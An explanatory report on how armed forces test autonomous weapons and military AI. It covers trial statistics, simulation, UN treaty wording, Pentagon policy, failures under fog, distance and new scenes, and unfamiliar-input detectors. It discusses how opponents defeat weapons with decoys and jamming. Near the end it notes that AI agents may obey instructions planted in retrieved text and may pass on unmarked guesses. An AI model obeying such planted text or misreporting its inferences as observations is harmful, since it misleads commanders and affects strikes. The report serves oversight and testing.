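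Some of these places are also where autonomous weapons are most useful. According to Boulanin and colleagues, one advantage of these weapons is that they can continue to operate where remote control is not viable. These are often areas where the enemy has jammers and air defences, which also keep away the aircraft that would look for civilians. A commander who has a drone over the target all day knows more about who is there but has less need for a weapon that finds targets by itself.

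A user should also be careful with a report that nobody saw any civilians. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a family is sheltering near a radar, and a reconnaissance flight would notice them 60% of the time if they were there. After one flight that finds nobody, the chance that the family is there is still about 29%. After a second, it is about 14% if the flights are independent. But if the family stays indoors, each flight may miss them for the same reason, and even a tenth flight would add almost nothing to the first.

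## What reliability testing can show

Repeated weapon tests may add little if they all miss a problem for the same reason, just as a tenth reconnaissance flight adds little if it misses the family for the same reason as the first nine. When trials are independent, testers can calculate how strongly a run of successes supports a claim of reliability. They can show moderate reliability under one set of conditions with relatively few trials, but showing high reliability takes thousands. Even then, trials in dry weather don't show how a weapon behaves in snow.

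### Trials without a failure

Suppose a weapon has probability *R* of succeeding in any one trial, and testers run *n* independent trials under the same conditions. The probability that every trial succeeds is *R*ⁿ. A weapon with a reliability of 90% will get through ten trials without a failure about 35% of the time. Ten successful launches in a row therefore give a commander only weak evidence that a weapon is more than 90% reliable.

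Testers use the same expression to find the lowest reliability that a clean record leaves plausible. By convention, they rule out any value of *R* that would produce such a record no more than 5% of the time. They then say that they have shown a higher reliability "at 95% confidence". The number of trials they need follows from

*R*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *R*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. To show 90% reliability, they need 29 trials without a failure. They need 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. As a shortcut, they can divide three by the failure rate they are prepared to accept, so a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

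Ten successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that a system's reliability is at least about 74%, and a single success shows only that it is at least 5%. A successful demonstration is therefore very weak evidence of reliability, although armed forces often treat it as a milestone. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) discusses the nine-level scale on which the Pentagon rates the maturity of new technology. An AI component can reach level seven, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail when it meets inputs unlike its training data.

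A weapon that fails once in the 299 trials does not pass. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials to show 99% reliability, because they must bring the probability of *at most* one failure, *R*ⁿ + *nR*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *R*), down to 0.05. The main benefit of the extra 174 trials is that good weapons are more likely to pass. A weapon that is 99.9% reliable would pass the 299-trial test only 74% of the time, but the 473-trial test 92% of the time. Testers can't switch from one plan to the other after seeing a failure, because a weapon just under 99% reliable would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

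### What the 95% refers to

The 95% confidence level means that a weapon with a reliability below 99% would pass the 299-trial test less than 5% of the time. The probability that a weapon which passed is at least 99% reliable may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the weapons were to begin with.

Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs, of which ten are 99.9% reliable and 90 are just under 99%. About seven of the good designs will pass, along with four or five of the others. More than a third of the designs that pass will fall short of the requirement, even though the testers made no mistakes.

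Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A manufacturer whose weapon is just under 99% reliable might fail the test, make a change that has no real effect and try again. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. Readers of a test report therefore need to know how many attempts came before it.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. With a frozen model, 299 runs of one image amount to a single trial. Field trials on the same day share light, crew and ground. If testers run *m* trials a day and results from the same day have a correlation of ρ, their *n* trials are equivalent to roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 trials a day for ten days and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77. If none failed, they would show roughly 96% reliability, rather than the 99% that 300 independent trials would show.

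Testers must also decide what counts as a trial. Launches at a target show how often the munition finds and hits it, but not how often it strikes something else. To measure that, testers must count each civilian object that comes within the munition's view as a trial. To show that a weapon would wrongly strike no more than one vehicle in ten missions at the depot with 400 civilian vehicles, they would have to expose it to almost 12,000 civilian vehicles without it striking any.

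### From 129,168 trials to a few hundred

All these figures apply to one set of conditions. Suppose a munition has to work on four kinds of terrain, in four kinds of weather, at three light levels, among three densities of civilians and under three levels of jamming. That makes 432 combinations (4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). Testers would need 299 trials for each, or 129,168 in total, to show 99% reliability in every combination. At a hypothetical $50,000 each, the munitions alone would cost about $6.5 billion. Even then, a munition that was just under 99% reliable everywhere would pass by luck in about 22 of the 432 combinations.

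Testers need far fewer trials if they are willing to assume something about how the conditions affect the weapon.

In a designed experiment, testers change several factors at once in a pattern that lets them separate the effects afterwards. One trial in a forest, in rain and at dusk then provides information about all three conditions. If each factor acts independently of the others, the testers have to estimate only 13 quantities, a baseline and 12 differences from it. If pairs of factors can also interact, for example if low sun matters only on a wet road, the number rises to 70. That is still far below 432, but the testers have to assume that no three factors interact.

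Testers can look for faults with combination coverage, which means choosing conditions so that every pair of levels, such as snow with heavy jamming, occurs at least once. For these five factors, 16 well-chosen conditions can cover every pair, and 64 can cover every set of three. This works well for faults that appear whenever a particular pair occurs, as many ordinary software faults do. It works less well for a recognition model that fails one time in 20 under that pair, because a single trial would miss the problem 95% of the time.

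A statistical model can estimate performance in combinations of conditions that nobody tested. In logistic regression, for example, each factor raises or lowers the odds of success by a fixed proportion, and the model combines these effects into a prediction with a margin of error. The prediction may be wrong if the effects don't combine in this way. Very reliable weapons are harder to model, because if no trial fails, analysts can't learn which conditions cause failures. They can get more information from each trial by measuring how far the munition landed from its target, or how close the score from the weapon's AI came to the decision threshold, but they then have to assume that near misses indicate what causes real failures.

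Testers can also weight the conditions by expected use. If planners expect 2% of missions to take place in snow, about 2% of randomly chosen trials take place in snow. A total of 299 trials without a failure then shows 99% reliability on average over the expected missions. But this average can hide a serious weakness. A munition that fails half the time in snow and never fails elsewhere would still average 99%. In a winter campaign with 60% of missions in snow, its reliability would be 70%.

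| Approach | Size for the five factors | What testers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Test every combination | 129,168 trials | They have listed every factor that matters |
| Estimate separate effects | 13 quantities | Factors do not interact |
| Estimate effects and pairs | 70 quantities | No three factors interact |
| Cover every pair once | 16 conditions | Faults involve at most two factors and appear at once |
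| Sample by expected use | 299 trials | Actual use will match the forecast |

A sensible programme would combine several of these methods, perhaps using the 16 paired conditions to find and correct faults, then running 299 trials of the final version, weighted by expected use. A commander could then rely on the average reliability measured in those trials if her campaign resembled that expected use. To use the weapon in a snowy valley, she would still need trials in snow or a model that someone had checked in those conditions.

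### What simulation adds

Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable. Browne and Bailey think an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties to establish statistical confidence in it, especially for functions that affect safety. But a simulated success is evidence about the real weapon only if the simulator reproduces whatever would make that weapon fail.

Establishing that a simulation is fit for its purpose takes three stages. In verification, engineers check that the program calculates what its designers intended. In validation, they compare its results with the real world. In accreditation, an official accepts the simulation for a stated purpose, such as testing navigation but not target recognition.

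The best way to validate a simulator is with matched trials. Engineers predict the result of a live trial, run it, recreate the same scene in the simulator, and compare the live and simulated results. They should compare individual scenes as well as averages, because a simulator can get the average error rate right but predict errors in the wrong scenes. Live results can also be consistent with the simulator's prediction without being enough to confirm it. If the simulator predicts 98% success and 19 of 20 live trials succeed, the results fit the prediction, but a weapon with a reliability of only 85% would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

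The zero-failure formula also limits how much simulation can add. A weapon's failure rate in live use cannot exceed its failure rate in the simulator plus the rate at which simulated and live results disagree. Suppose a munition succeeds in a million simulated trials, and 29 matched live trials all agree with the simulator. The simulated failure rate is then close to zero, but the matched trials show only that disagreements occur less than 10% of the time. The evidence therefore supports a live reliability of about 90%, the same as 29 live successes would have shown without a simulator.

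A million simulated successes don't by themselves raise the reliability that testers can claim for conditions they have already tested live. Simulation is more useful for finding failures, which engineers can then try to reproduce in the field. It can also provide evidence about conditions too rare or dangerous to test, such as a crowded street, but only if the simulation would match real results there as it did on the test range. That assumption is easier to defend for a munition's flight, which follows known physics, than for a trained model's output on a street scene.

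### "Realistic" or "representative"

Governments in the UN expert group have argued about the same problem. An earlier draft of the group's text recommended tests that included "realistic simulations". According to the UN transcript of the morning meeting on 2 September 2026, in den Bosch explained that delegations disagreed about what made a simulation realistic. He had also adjusted the wording over time to keep states from using a battlefield as a testing ground, and he suggested a version without the word "realistic".

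The ICRC wanted the word "realistic" restored, so that simulations would match the place where a weapon would be used as closely as possible. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had already called it essential to keep tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". As a compromise, the ICRC proposed simulations that were, as far as feasible, representative of the expected environment. Ireland added that purely virtual simulations could not provide a reasonable level of certainty about a weapon's performance in changing situations.

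According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom wanted the text to call for simulations only "when necessary", because other methods may sometimes establish a weapon's performance. The delegate from Utrecht University was more concerned about the removal of the word "variable", because without it readers could take the text to permit tests in a narrow range of environments unlike those of actual use. Her delegation proposed testing in "representative and anticipated" environments, with simulation as one of several methods.

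"Realistic" and "representative" describe different properties, and testers need both. A simulation is realistic if the weapon behaves in each scene as it would in the real one. A set of scenes is representative if it has the same mix of conditions as future missions. Photographically accurate scenes of one dry valley would be realistic but not representative. A crude simulator could have the right proportions of snow, dusk and traffic and still be useless, because the model responds differently to its simplified trucks than to real ones. The ICRC's compromise covers both properties if "representative" describes the individual scenes as well as their mix, but a negotiator could easily read the word more narrowly.

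Russia proposed "simulations in the operational environment", which might mean a simulated battlefield or an exercise on a real one. Brazil warned against any change that could suggest testing in real operations. The warning matters because combat is the most realistic test, and the people nearby have not agreed to take part. States could still learn from weapons they have already tested and fielded without going against this warning.

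Stop Killer Robots doubts that realistic simulations can do much, arguing that they indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave but that testers cannot reliably use them for more complex ones. This is partly right, because engineers can seldom infer how a trained model will behave in untested cases from how it behaved in tested ones. But the zero-failure calculation works for both simple and complex weapons, provided that testers can obtain a representative sample of scenes.

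### Twenty-one flights of an AI-controlled fighter

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme shows how far serious public testing has got. It put trained software in control of a modified F-16 in mock dogfights without live weapons, but it did not test a weapon that selects its own targets.

DARPA began testing AI dogfighting in simulation, where a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds in August 2020. The program had exact information about its opponent's position, which a pilot in a real fight would not have. DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, with safety pilots on board who could switch the software off. Between December 2022 and September 2023 the team flew 21 test flights, starting with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. DARPA reported in 2024 that the safety pilots never had to switch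 the software off during the dogfights, but it did not reveal who won.

Building up from simulation to easy manoeuvres and then hard ones is good test design, because it exposes faults while they are still cheap to fix and survivable. However, the flights are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 were independent trials of one unchanged system and none went wrong, they would show a reliability of only about 87%. In fact, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the last flights tested a different system from the first. DARPA set out to show that such software could fly safely under supervision, and the results support that, but they would not justify flying it without a safety pilot.

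### What national rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. One of its purposes is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. It calls for rigorous verification and validation, and for realistic developmental and operational tests. Engineers use developmental tests to find faults while they are building a system. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the finished system. The aim is for weapons to work as anticipated in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area has to end the engagement or prompt the operator for further input.

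The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Another rewrite is under way or recently complete. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the compressed schedule and asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies. An annual review makes sense for fast-moving technology. Testers most need to know whether a new text keeps the requirements for realistic operational tests and for new tests after changes.

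Other Pentagon documents give more detailed guidance than the directive. Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and its companion, 5000.102, covers the validation of simulations. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering has separate guidance for developmental tests. Congress also requires a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, as LawAI explains in its commentary on the fiscal 2026 defence act.

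Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the military services would judge their tests and report to lawmakers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The services still run their own operational tests, but fewer independent specialists now check whether a test plan covers the right conditions. That check matters because a poorly chosen sample of conditions is hard to spot from the results alone.

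Some testing is moving to organisations that also promote autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a new Pentagon office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a proposed robotics command its own operational test authority. Testers who work beside operators can quickly learn which conditions matter, but they may find it hard to fail a weapon that their own organisation is under pressure to deploy.

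In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, which call for verification and real-time monitoring. The division that manages training on those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to estimate how common these problems are among the more than 300, but the staff shortage affects the whole department.

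Outsiders can rarely check individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which systems had gone through the approval process under Directive 3000.09.

NATO and British policies are broader. NATO's principles of responsible use date from October 2021 and were revised in July 2024, and the current British policy, JSP 936, dates from November 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Under NATO's principle of reliability, AI applications should have well-defined uses, and members should test them within those uses throughout each application's life. In its 2024 strategy, NATO also plans a shared network of testing and validation facilities. JSP 936 ties reliability to the operational design domain, so a British project team must first state where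 its system should work.

None of these policies sets a minimum reliability, a confidence level or a number of trials. This is reasonable, because a decoy drone and a munition for use near towns should not have to meet the same figure. But it also lets a project team call a test "rigorous" after either 30 trials or 3,000. A rule could leave the figures open and still require every team to state the reliability it had shown, the confidence level and the test conditions.

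### When the software changes

Test results apply only to the version tested, so strictly speaking, any software change resets the number of relevant trials to zero. A team that updated a weapon every two weeks would need 7,774 new trials a year to keep showing 99% reliability.

Directive 3000.09 takes the more practical approach of requiring regression tests after a change. These repeat earlier tests on the new version to check that critical safety features still work. Any new operating state needs further tests. Such testing suits software with written rules, because engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. But retraining a recognition model can alter almost every number inside it, so a small correction to improve recognition in snow may also change how the model classifies buses.

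Testers can measure the difference between the old and new versions cheaply by replaying recorded scenes through both. The new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the share of scenes on which the two behave differently. Suppose testers have shown 99% reliability for the old version, and the new one behaves differently on 12 of 10,000 recorded scenes. At 95% confidence, the two versions differ on less than 0.2% of such scenes, so the old trials still support a reliability of about 98.8% for the new version. Testers can then examine the 12 scenes one by one. The method fails if the recordings don't represent the place of use, or if developers have trained the new version on them.

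Replays could also help with a dispute about when changes to a weapon require a new legal review. The UN draft called for one after changes with a "substantial impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep that threshold so that minor amendments wouldn't trigger reviews. New Zealand replied that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial. Reviewers could use a replay to measure a change's impact before deciding whether to begin a review, though whether that impact is "substantial" would remain a legal question.

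The Pentagon faces a similar choice with defences against drones. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The services must also use test results from other services and agencies to speed up approvals. Officials can give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

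Delay can kill people when drones are already attacking a base, and pooling test results is statistically sound if the system and conditions are the same. But 299 successes at a desert base aren't evidence about an airport just because another service has accepted the paperwork. A reviewer who reuses those results has to compare software versions, surroundings and nearby air traffic. The memo's 10-day target for legal reviews leaves little time for this if the original testers kept poor records.

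Pentagon software guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 aims in part to improve records. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These are useful checks on individual changes, but a reviewer cannot tell from the code how a retrained model will respond to a new street.

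Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants in the UN talks wanted users to receive new training and technical support when AI systems were modified, and that a few wanted testing to be required rather than recommended.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* proposes a way to manage evidence that becomes outdated. The paper is about AI agents, but the method also suits simpler weapons. A team states a claim, such as 99% reliability over dry ground, then sets out the evidence and explains how it supports the claim. The team also names the conditions under which the evidence expires and a person responsible for acting on them. Evidence might expire when the model changes, when a unit first takes the munition into snow, or after a fixed period. The method requires someone to monitor for these conditions, but three of the ten officials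 in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

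## Why performance changes between the test and the field

Test results predict a weapon's performance in the field only if its sensors record the same kinds of scene as in the trials, the opponent does no more to mislead it, its software stays the same, and other machines around it behave as they did before. All of these conditions tend to fail in war, so the results can stop applying even if nobody has altered the weapon. The weapon's output can still look normal when this happens.

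### Unfamiliar scenes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. It means the trials were not a fair sample of later missions. Recent experiments with radar, infrared and ordinary cameras show that the effect on performance can be large.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public dataset. The training images showed vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. The network identified the correct type in 96.8% of other images from those two scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

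To find out what the network relied on, Shaya repeated the training with part of each image blanked out. With the vehicle hidden and only its surroundings visible, the network identified 75.6% of the vehicles in the familiar scenes but only 6.9% in the new ones. With only a square around the vehicle visible, accuracy in the new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. The surroundings had misled the original network, as with the churned mud around the self-propelled guns. But hiding them recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost, so the background explains only part of the fall. A second network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better in the new scenes, with an accuracy of 16.8%.

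An infrared detector can also perform worse on images unlike those it was trained on. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared images taken by drones. They measured its mean average precision (mAP), which is not the percentage of vehicles found but a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and locates them accurately, and falls when it makes false reports. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the three datasets used in training and 50.8 on a fourth dataset with a similar viewpoint. On a fifth, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up, it scored 25.6.

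The fifth dataset may be harder. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from that dataset to the training, the score rose to 52.3, still below 63.3. Training on the new setting could therefore recover about 27 of the 38 points lost, and the rest may reflect harder images. They also converted ordinary colour photographs of the new setting into artificial infrared images, which raised the score to as much as 40.6. An army that can photograph an area but has no infrared images of it might therefore recover about half of the loss before sending a weapon there.

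Weather can reduce performance much faster than testers might expect. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten densities of artificial fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground. A detector trained in clear air had a mean average precision of 56.7 without fog, 37.3 in the lightest fog, 6.6 at the sixth density and 2.2 in the thickest. A tester who tried only clear air and the thickest fog, and drew a straight line between the two results, would have predicted about 18 at the sixth density. Interpolating between widely spaced test conditions can therefore badly overstate performance.

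When the researchers included foggy images in the training, the detector's score at the sixth fog density rose from 6.6 to 36.5, but its score in clear air fell from 56.7 to 51.5. In the thickest fog, it still scored only 9.3. The fog was computer-generated and thickest at the centre of the image, where most of the drones were. Evenly spread fog reduced the score less, but the score still fell steeply at the lower densities.

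Even a modest change in distance can reduce a detector's performance. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on thermal images of two military and two civilian vehicles at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. It scored 99.6 at those distances and 37.7 at 3 kilometres, where about half of its detections were wrong. The first score is probably inflated because the dataset had only one video for each vehicle, distance and time of day, so the test images at 1 to 2.5 kilometres came from the same videos as the training images.

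| Experiment | Images | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya | Radar images of vehicles | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct in new scenes |
| Eker and colleagues | Infrared images from drones | mAP 63.3 | mAP 50.8 from a similar viewpoint, 25.6 from much lower |
| Levy Birkental and colleagues | Colour video of drones | mAP 56.7 in clear air | mAP 37.3 in the lightest fog, 2.2 in the thickest |
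| Safdar and colleagues | Thermal images of vehicles | mAP 99.6 | mAP 37.7 at a greater distance |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the sensors. None of the detectors was a fielded weapon, and armed forces may have larger and better collections of images. But all four detectors lost accuracy when conditions changed, and a user could not have seen this from the results for familiar conditions alone.

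A user can notice fog or a change of landscape if someone has told her that it matters. She is less likely to notice its effect on the system from the output. The drone detector found 92% of the drones in its images in clear air but only 38% at the third fog density, and a user watching only its output could not distinguish a missed drone from the absence of one.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

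Reliability trials treat failures as random. Suppose a weapon is used in 100 equally common situations, and it always works in 99 of them and always fails in the other. Its average reliability is 99%. If an opponent learns which situation makes it fail and can create that situation at will, the weapon's reliability against that opponent is zero, even though neither the weapon nor the test report was faulty.

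Opponents can hide military objects, make other objects resemble them, or disrupt a weapon's sensors. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, includes deliberate manipulation and jamming among the disturbances a system should withstand, alongside natural ones such as image noise and partly hidden targets. The natural disturbances are easier to sample because they don't change in response to how the weapon performs, as an opponent's tactics can.

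Testers therefore need a red team, a group that plays the opponent and looks for weaknesses. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, a team with more skill, time or knowledge of the weapon still might. The arithmetic for a run of successful trials does not apply to red-team results, because an opponent's attempts are not a random sample of the conditions of use.

Test results also become outdated as an opponent learns about the weapon. Every strike gives the opponent information about what the weapon attacks, and a munition that fails to explode may let the opponent recover its sensors and software. A model could therefore become less reliable over a campaign even if its code doesn't change.

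Jamming is often noticeable because a signal disappears or readings conflict. A good decoy is much harder to notice because it produces sensor readings like those of a real target, so the weapon may misidentify it with high confidence. The user may discover the error only by inspecting what the weapon struck, which is difficult in enemy-held territory.

### Software that changes after the test

Test results may not hold if the software has changed since the test. A user can tell from the version number that an ordinary update has been installed, but not whether it has made the weapon better or worse.

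In the infrared experiment, one of the image generators that Eker and colleagues tried sometimes moved vehicles slightly when it converted colour photographs, so the labels no longer matched the vehicles' positions. Adding these images to the training data lowered the detector's score from 50.8 to 46.3 on the fourth dataset and from 25.6 to 21.1 on the fifth. But on the original test images, none of the detectors trained with artificial images lost more than 0.4 points.

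A regression test that only repeated the original trials would have revealed almost nothing wrong with this update, even though the update made the detector worse in the areas it was meant for. A team that updates a weapon for a new area therefore needs both the old tests and test images from that area with checked labels.

A system that learns in use can change without a new version number. Suppose a munition shares data with other munitions after each strike, and the software treats every object struck as a confirmed target. If the first munition hits a bus by mistake, the software learns to classify similar buses as targets. The user would see the same version number and perhaps a rise in the system's reported confidence. Browne and Bailey argue that armed forces need version control and continued monitoring because a system that was ready when they fielded it may not stay ready.

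### Other automated systems nearby

Tests of a single weapon assume that no other machine will affect it. Among 20 machines, 190 pairs could affect each other, before counting larger groups. Even simple weapons can interact. For example, if one munition sets a truck on fire, another that searches for hot engines might dive at the flames. Neither munition would report a fault, because both would have worked as designed.

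Machines that share information can also spread mistakes. Suppose three drones each misidentify 2% of buses as missile launchers, and the group strikes only if at least two agree. If their errors are independent, the group will strike about 0.12% of the buses. If all three run the same model and view the bus from a similar angle, they may all make the same mistake, and the rate could stay close to 2%. The user sees agreement in both cases, but it is much weaker evidence of a correct identification when the drones are prone to the same errors.

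Someone has to watch the whole group and compare its reports with information from outside the group to notice such problems. Testers also need to try the group in the numbers and combinations that commanders will use. A successful test of three drones is little evidence that thirty will work well together, or that three will work well beside an ally's air defences.

### How a system can detect that it is out of its depth

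A weapon would be safer if it could detect that it had left its operating envelope. The simplest warning sign is a low confidence score, but many recognition models calculate confidence in a way that can produce high scores for unfamiliar inputs.

Such a model gives each type it was trained to recognize a raw score *z*, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, using *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). Suppose it was trained to recognize only tanks, trucks and buses, and a tractor produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, respectively. The model will report "tank" with 94% confidence, even if real tanks usually produce a raw score of 12 for "tank". The percentage measures only how well "tank" fits compared with the other two answers.

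Engineers can calibrate a model so that its confidence scores match how often it is right, but they do this with existing images, and the match may not hold in a new scene. In the fog experiment, the detector trained on fog still gave its correct detections confidence scores clustered near 0.8 in the thickest fog, although its mAP had fallen from 51.5 to 9.3. A monitor that tracked only those scores would have given little warning that the detector was missing drones.

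An unfamiliar-input detector asks instead whether an object resembles anything in the training data. In one common design, the recognition model describes each object by a set of numbers, called features. Engineers record the average *μ* and the spread *σ* of each feature for every known type, and then calculate the distance

*d* = √(Σ((*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)²)

between a new object *x* and each type. If even the nearest type is too far away, the detector raises an alarm. For example, suppose tanks average 10 on one feature and 4 on another, with spreads of 1 and 0.5. A tractor that measures 12 and 5.5 is at a distance of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. If the two features vary independently along bell curves, 95% of tanks lie within 2.45, so the detector would flag the tractor.

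Some checks for unfamiliar conditions don't require analysing the image. Shaya also varied the depression angle, the angle at which the radar points down at the ground. Networks trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Since the system normally has data on its viewing angle, Shaya suggests that it compare this angle with those of the training images for each candidate type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. An autonomous weapon would have to hold fire instead, because it has no analyst to review the image.

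This rule is attractive because it works even if the model is confidently wrong. Another of Shaya's tests shows that a gap in the training images can produce a wrong identification instead of an obvious failure. Thirty vehicle types had training images from the angle used in the test, while the other ten had images only from an angle 45° away. The network correctly named 9.0% of the images of those ten types and assigned 89.5% to one of the thirty types with training images from the test angle. It got 68.6% of those thirty types right, so a quick check could have suggested that it was working fairly well. The network had no "unknown" option, and Shaya reports accuracy but not confidence scores, so the test does not show the network's confidence in its wrong answers.

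A different kind of monitor detects changes in a model's outputs over many objects. Suppose a model classified 10% of vehicles as targets in tests, and a monitor raises an alarm if the model classifies more than 10 of the last 50 that way. If nothing has changed, about 1% of groups of 50 will trigger a false alarm. If the rate doubles to 20%, only about 42% of groups will trigger the alarm. A munition that encounters 15 vehicles before it explodes provides too little data for this method. An alarm also doesn't show whether the model is making more mistakes or there are more tanks on the road.

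### What happens after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system then does something safer. Engineers can pair a complicated controller with a simple backup whose behaviour they can check much more thoroughly. When the monitor raises an alarm, the backup takes over. It might break off an attack, fly to a safe area or hand control to a person.

The backup has to work in the conditions that set off the alarm. If the enemy is sending false navigation signals, a backup that uses the same signals to fly home may take the munition over a town. Redundant parts help only if they don't all depend on the same information.

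The switch to the backup must also happen early enough to prevent the strike. If a munition dives at 60 metres per second, its monitor takes one second to decide and the backup takes three to pull out of the dive, the problem must be detectable at least 240 metres before impact. A detector that recognises a bus perfectly, but only within 100 metres, would be too late.

Holding fire is usually the safer response for a munition searching for trucks, but a ship's defensive gun that holds fire may let a missile through. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which error would be worse in each mode, and the user has to know what they decided.

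### Why the detector needs testing too

A detector for unfamiliar inputs can miss some of them and reject familiar inputs by mistake. Its error rates also depend on which unfamiliar inputs it receives. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) studied radar classifiers using a useful range of such inputs, including simulated versions of real vehicles, ordinary photographs and random noise. Random noise is easy to reject, but a civilian vehicle that closely resembles a military one is much harder, and that case matters most for a weapon.

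Suppose a munition encounters 50 tractors of a kind that its developers never considered, and its model mistakes 20% of them for missile launchers. Without a detector, it would strike 10 on average. A detector that flags 90% of the tractors would leave five. If the detector's misses are independent of the model's mistakes, the munition will strike one of those five on average. But the detector may use the same features as the model and miss the tractors that look most like launchers. The munition could then strike all five. Testers therefore have to measure the two together, because the detector flags 90% of the tractors in both cases.

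A stricter detector also rejects more real targets, especially familiar types of vehicle with new paint or damage. An opponent who learns what triggers the detector might use it to make the weapon hold fire. Testers should therefore try the detector against a red team, and against types of object and weather that its developers did not use to set the threshold. As with the weapon itself, testers need many trials to show a low miss rate, and the result holds only for the kinds of surprise they thought to include.

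### AI agents in command and control

These difficulties are greater with AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that plan a series of steps, consult databases and sensors, keep a memory and hand tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Such agents can affect a strike without firing a weapon, for example by supplying the map or report that leads a commander to believe a valley is empty before she launches an autonomous weapon over it.

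*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026, examines whether existing test methods are adequate for such systems. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

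**Specifiability** means that testers can describe the system's possible behaviour, inputs and connections well enough to choose representative tests. This is difficult with an agent, which chooses its own sources and invents its own sequences of actions. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester might class both as "move a unit" and try only one, although the second could be disastrous. An agent can also be deceived in a new way, because a language model may treat text it retrieves as an instruction.

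Stability means that repeated trials sample the same process, that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and that the system's objective stays fixed. Memory undermines stability because the information an agent stores can change while its software version stays the same, so no rule requires a new test. For example, an agent that passes a map of ships from one watch to the next may include its own guesses without marking them. The officer who takes over then cannot tell what a sensor observed from what the agent inferred.

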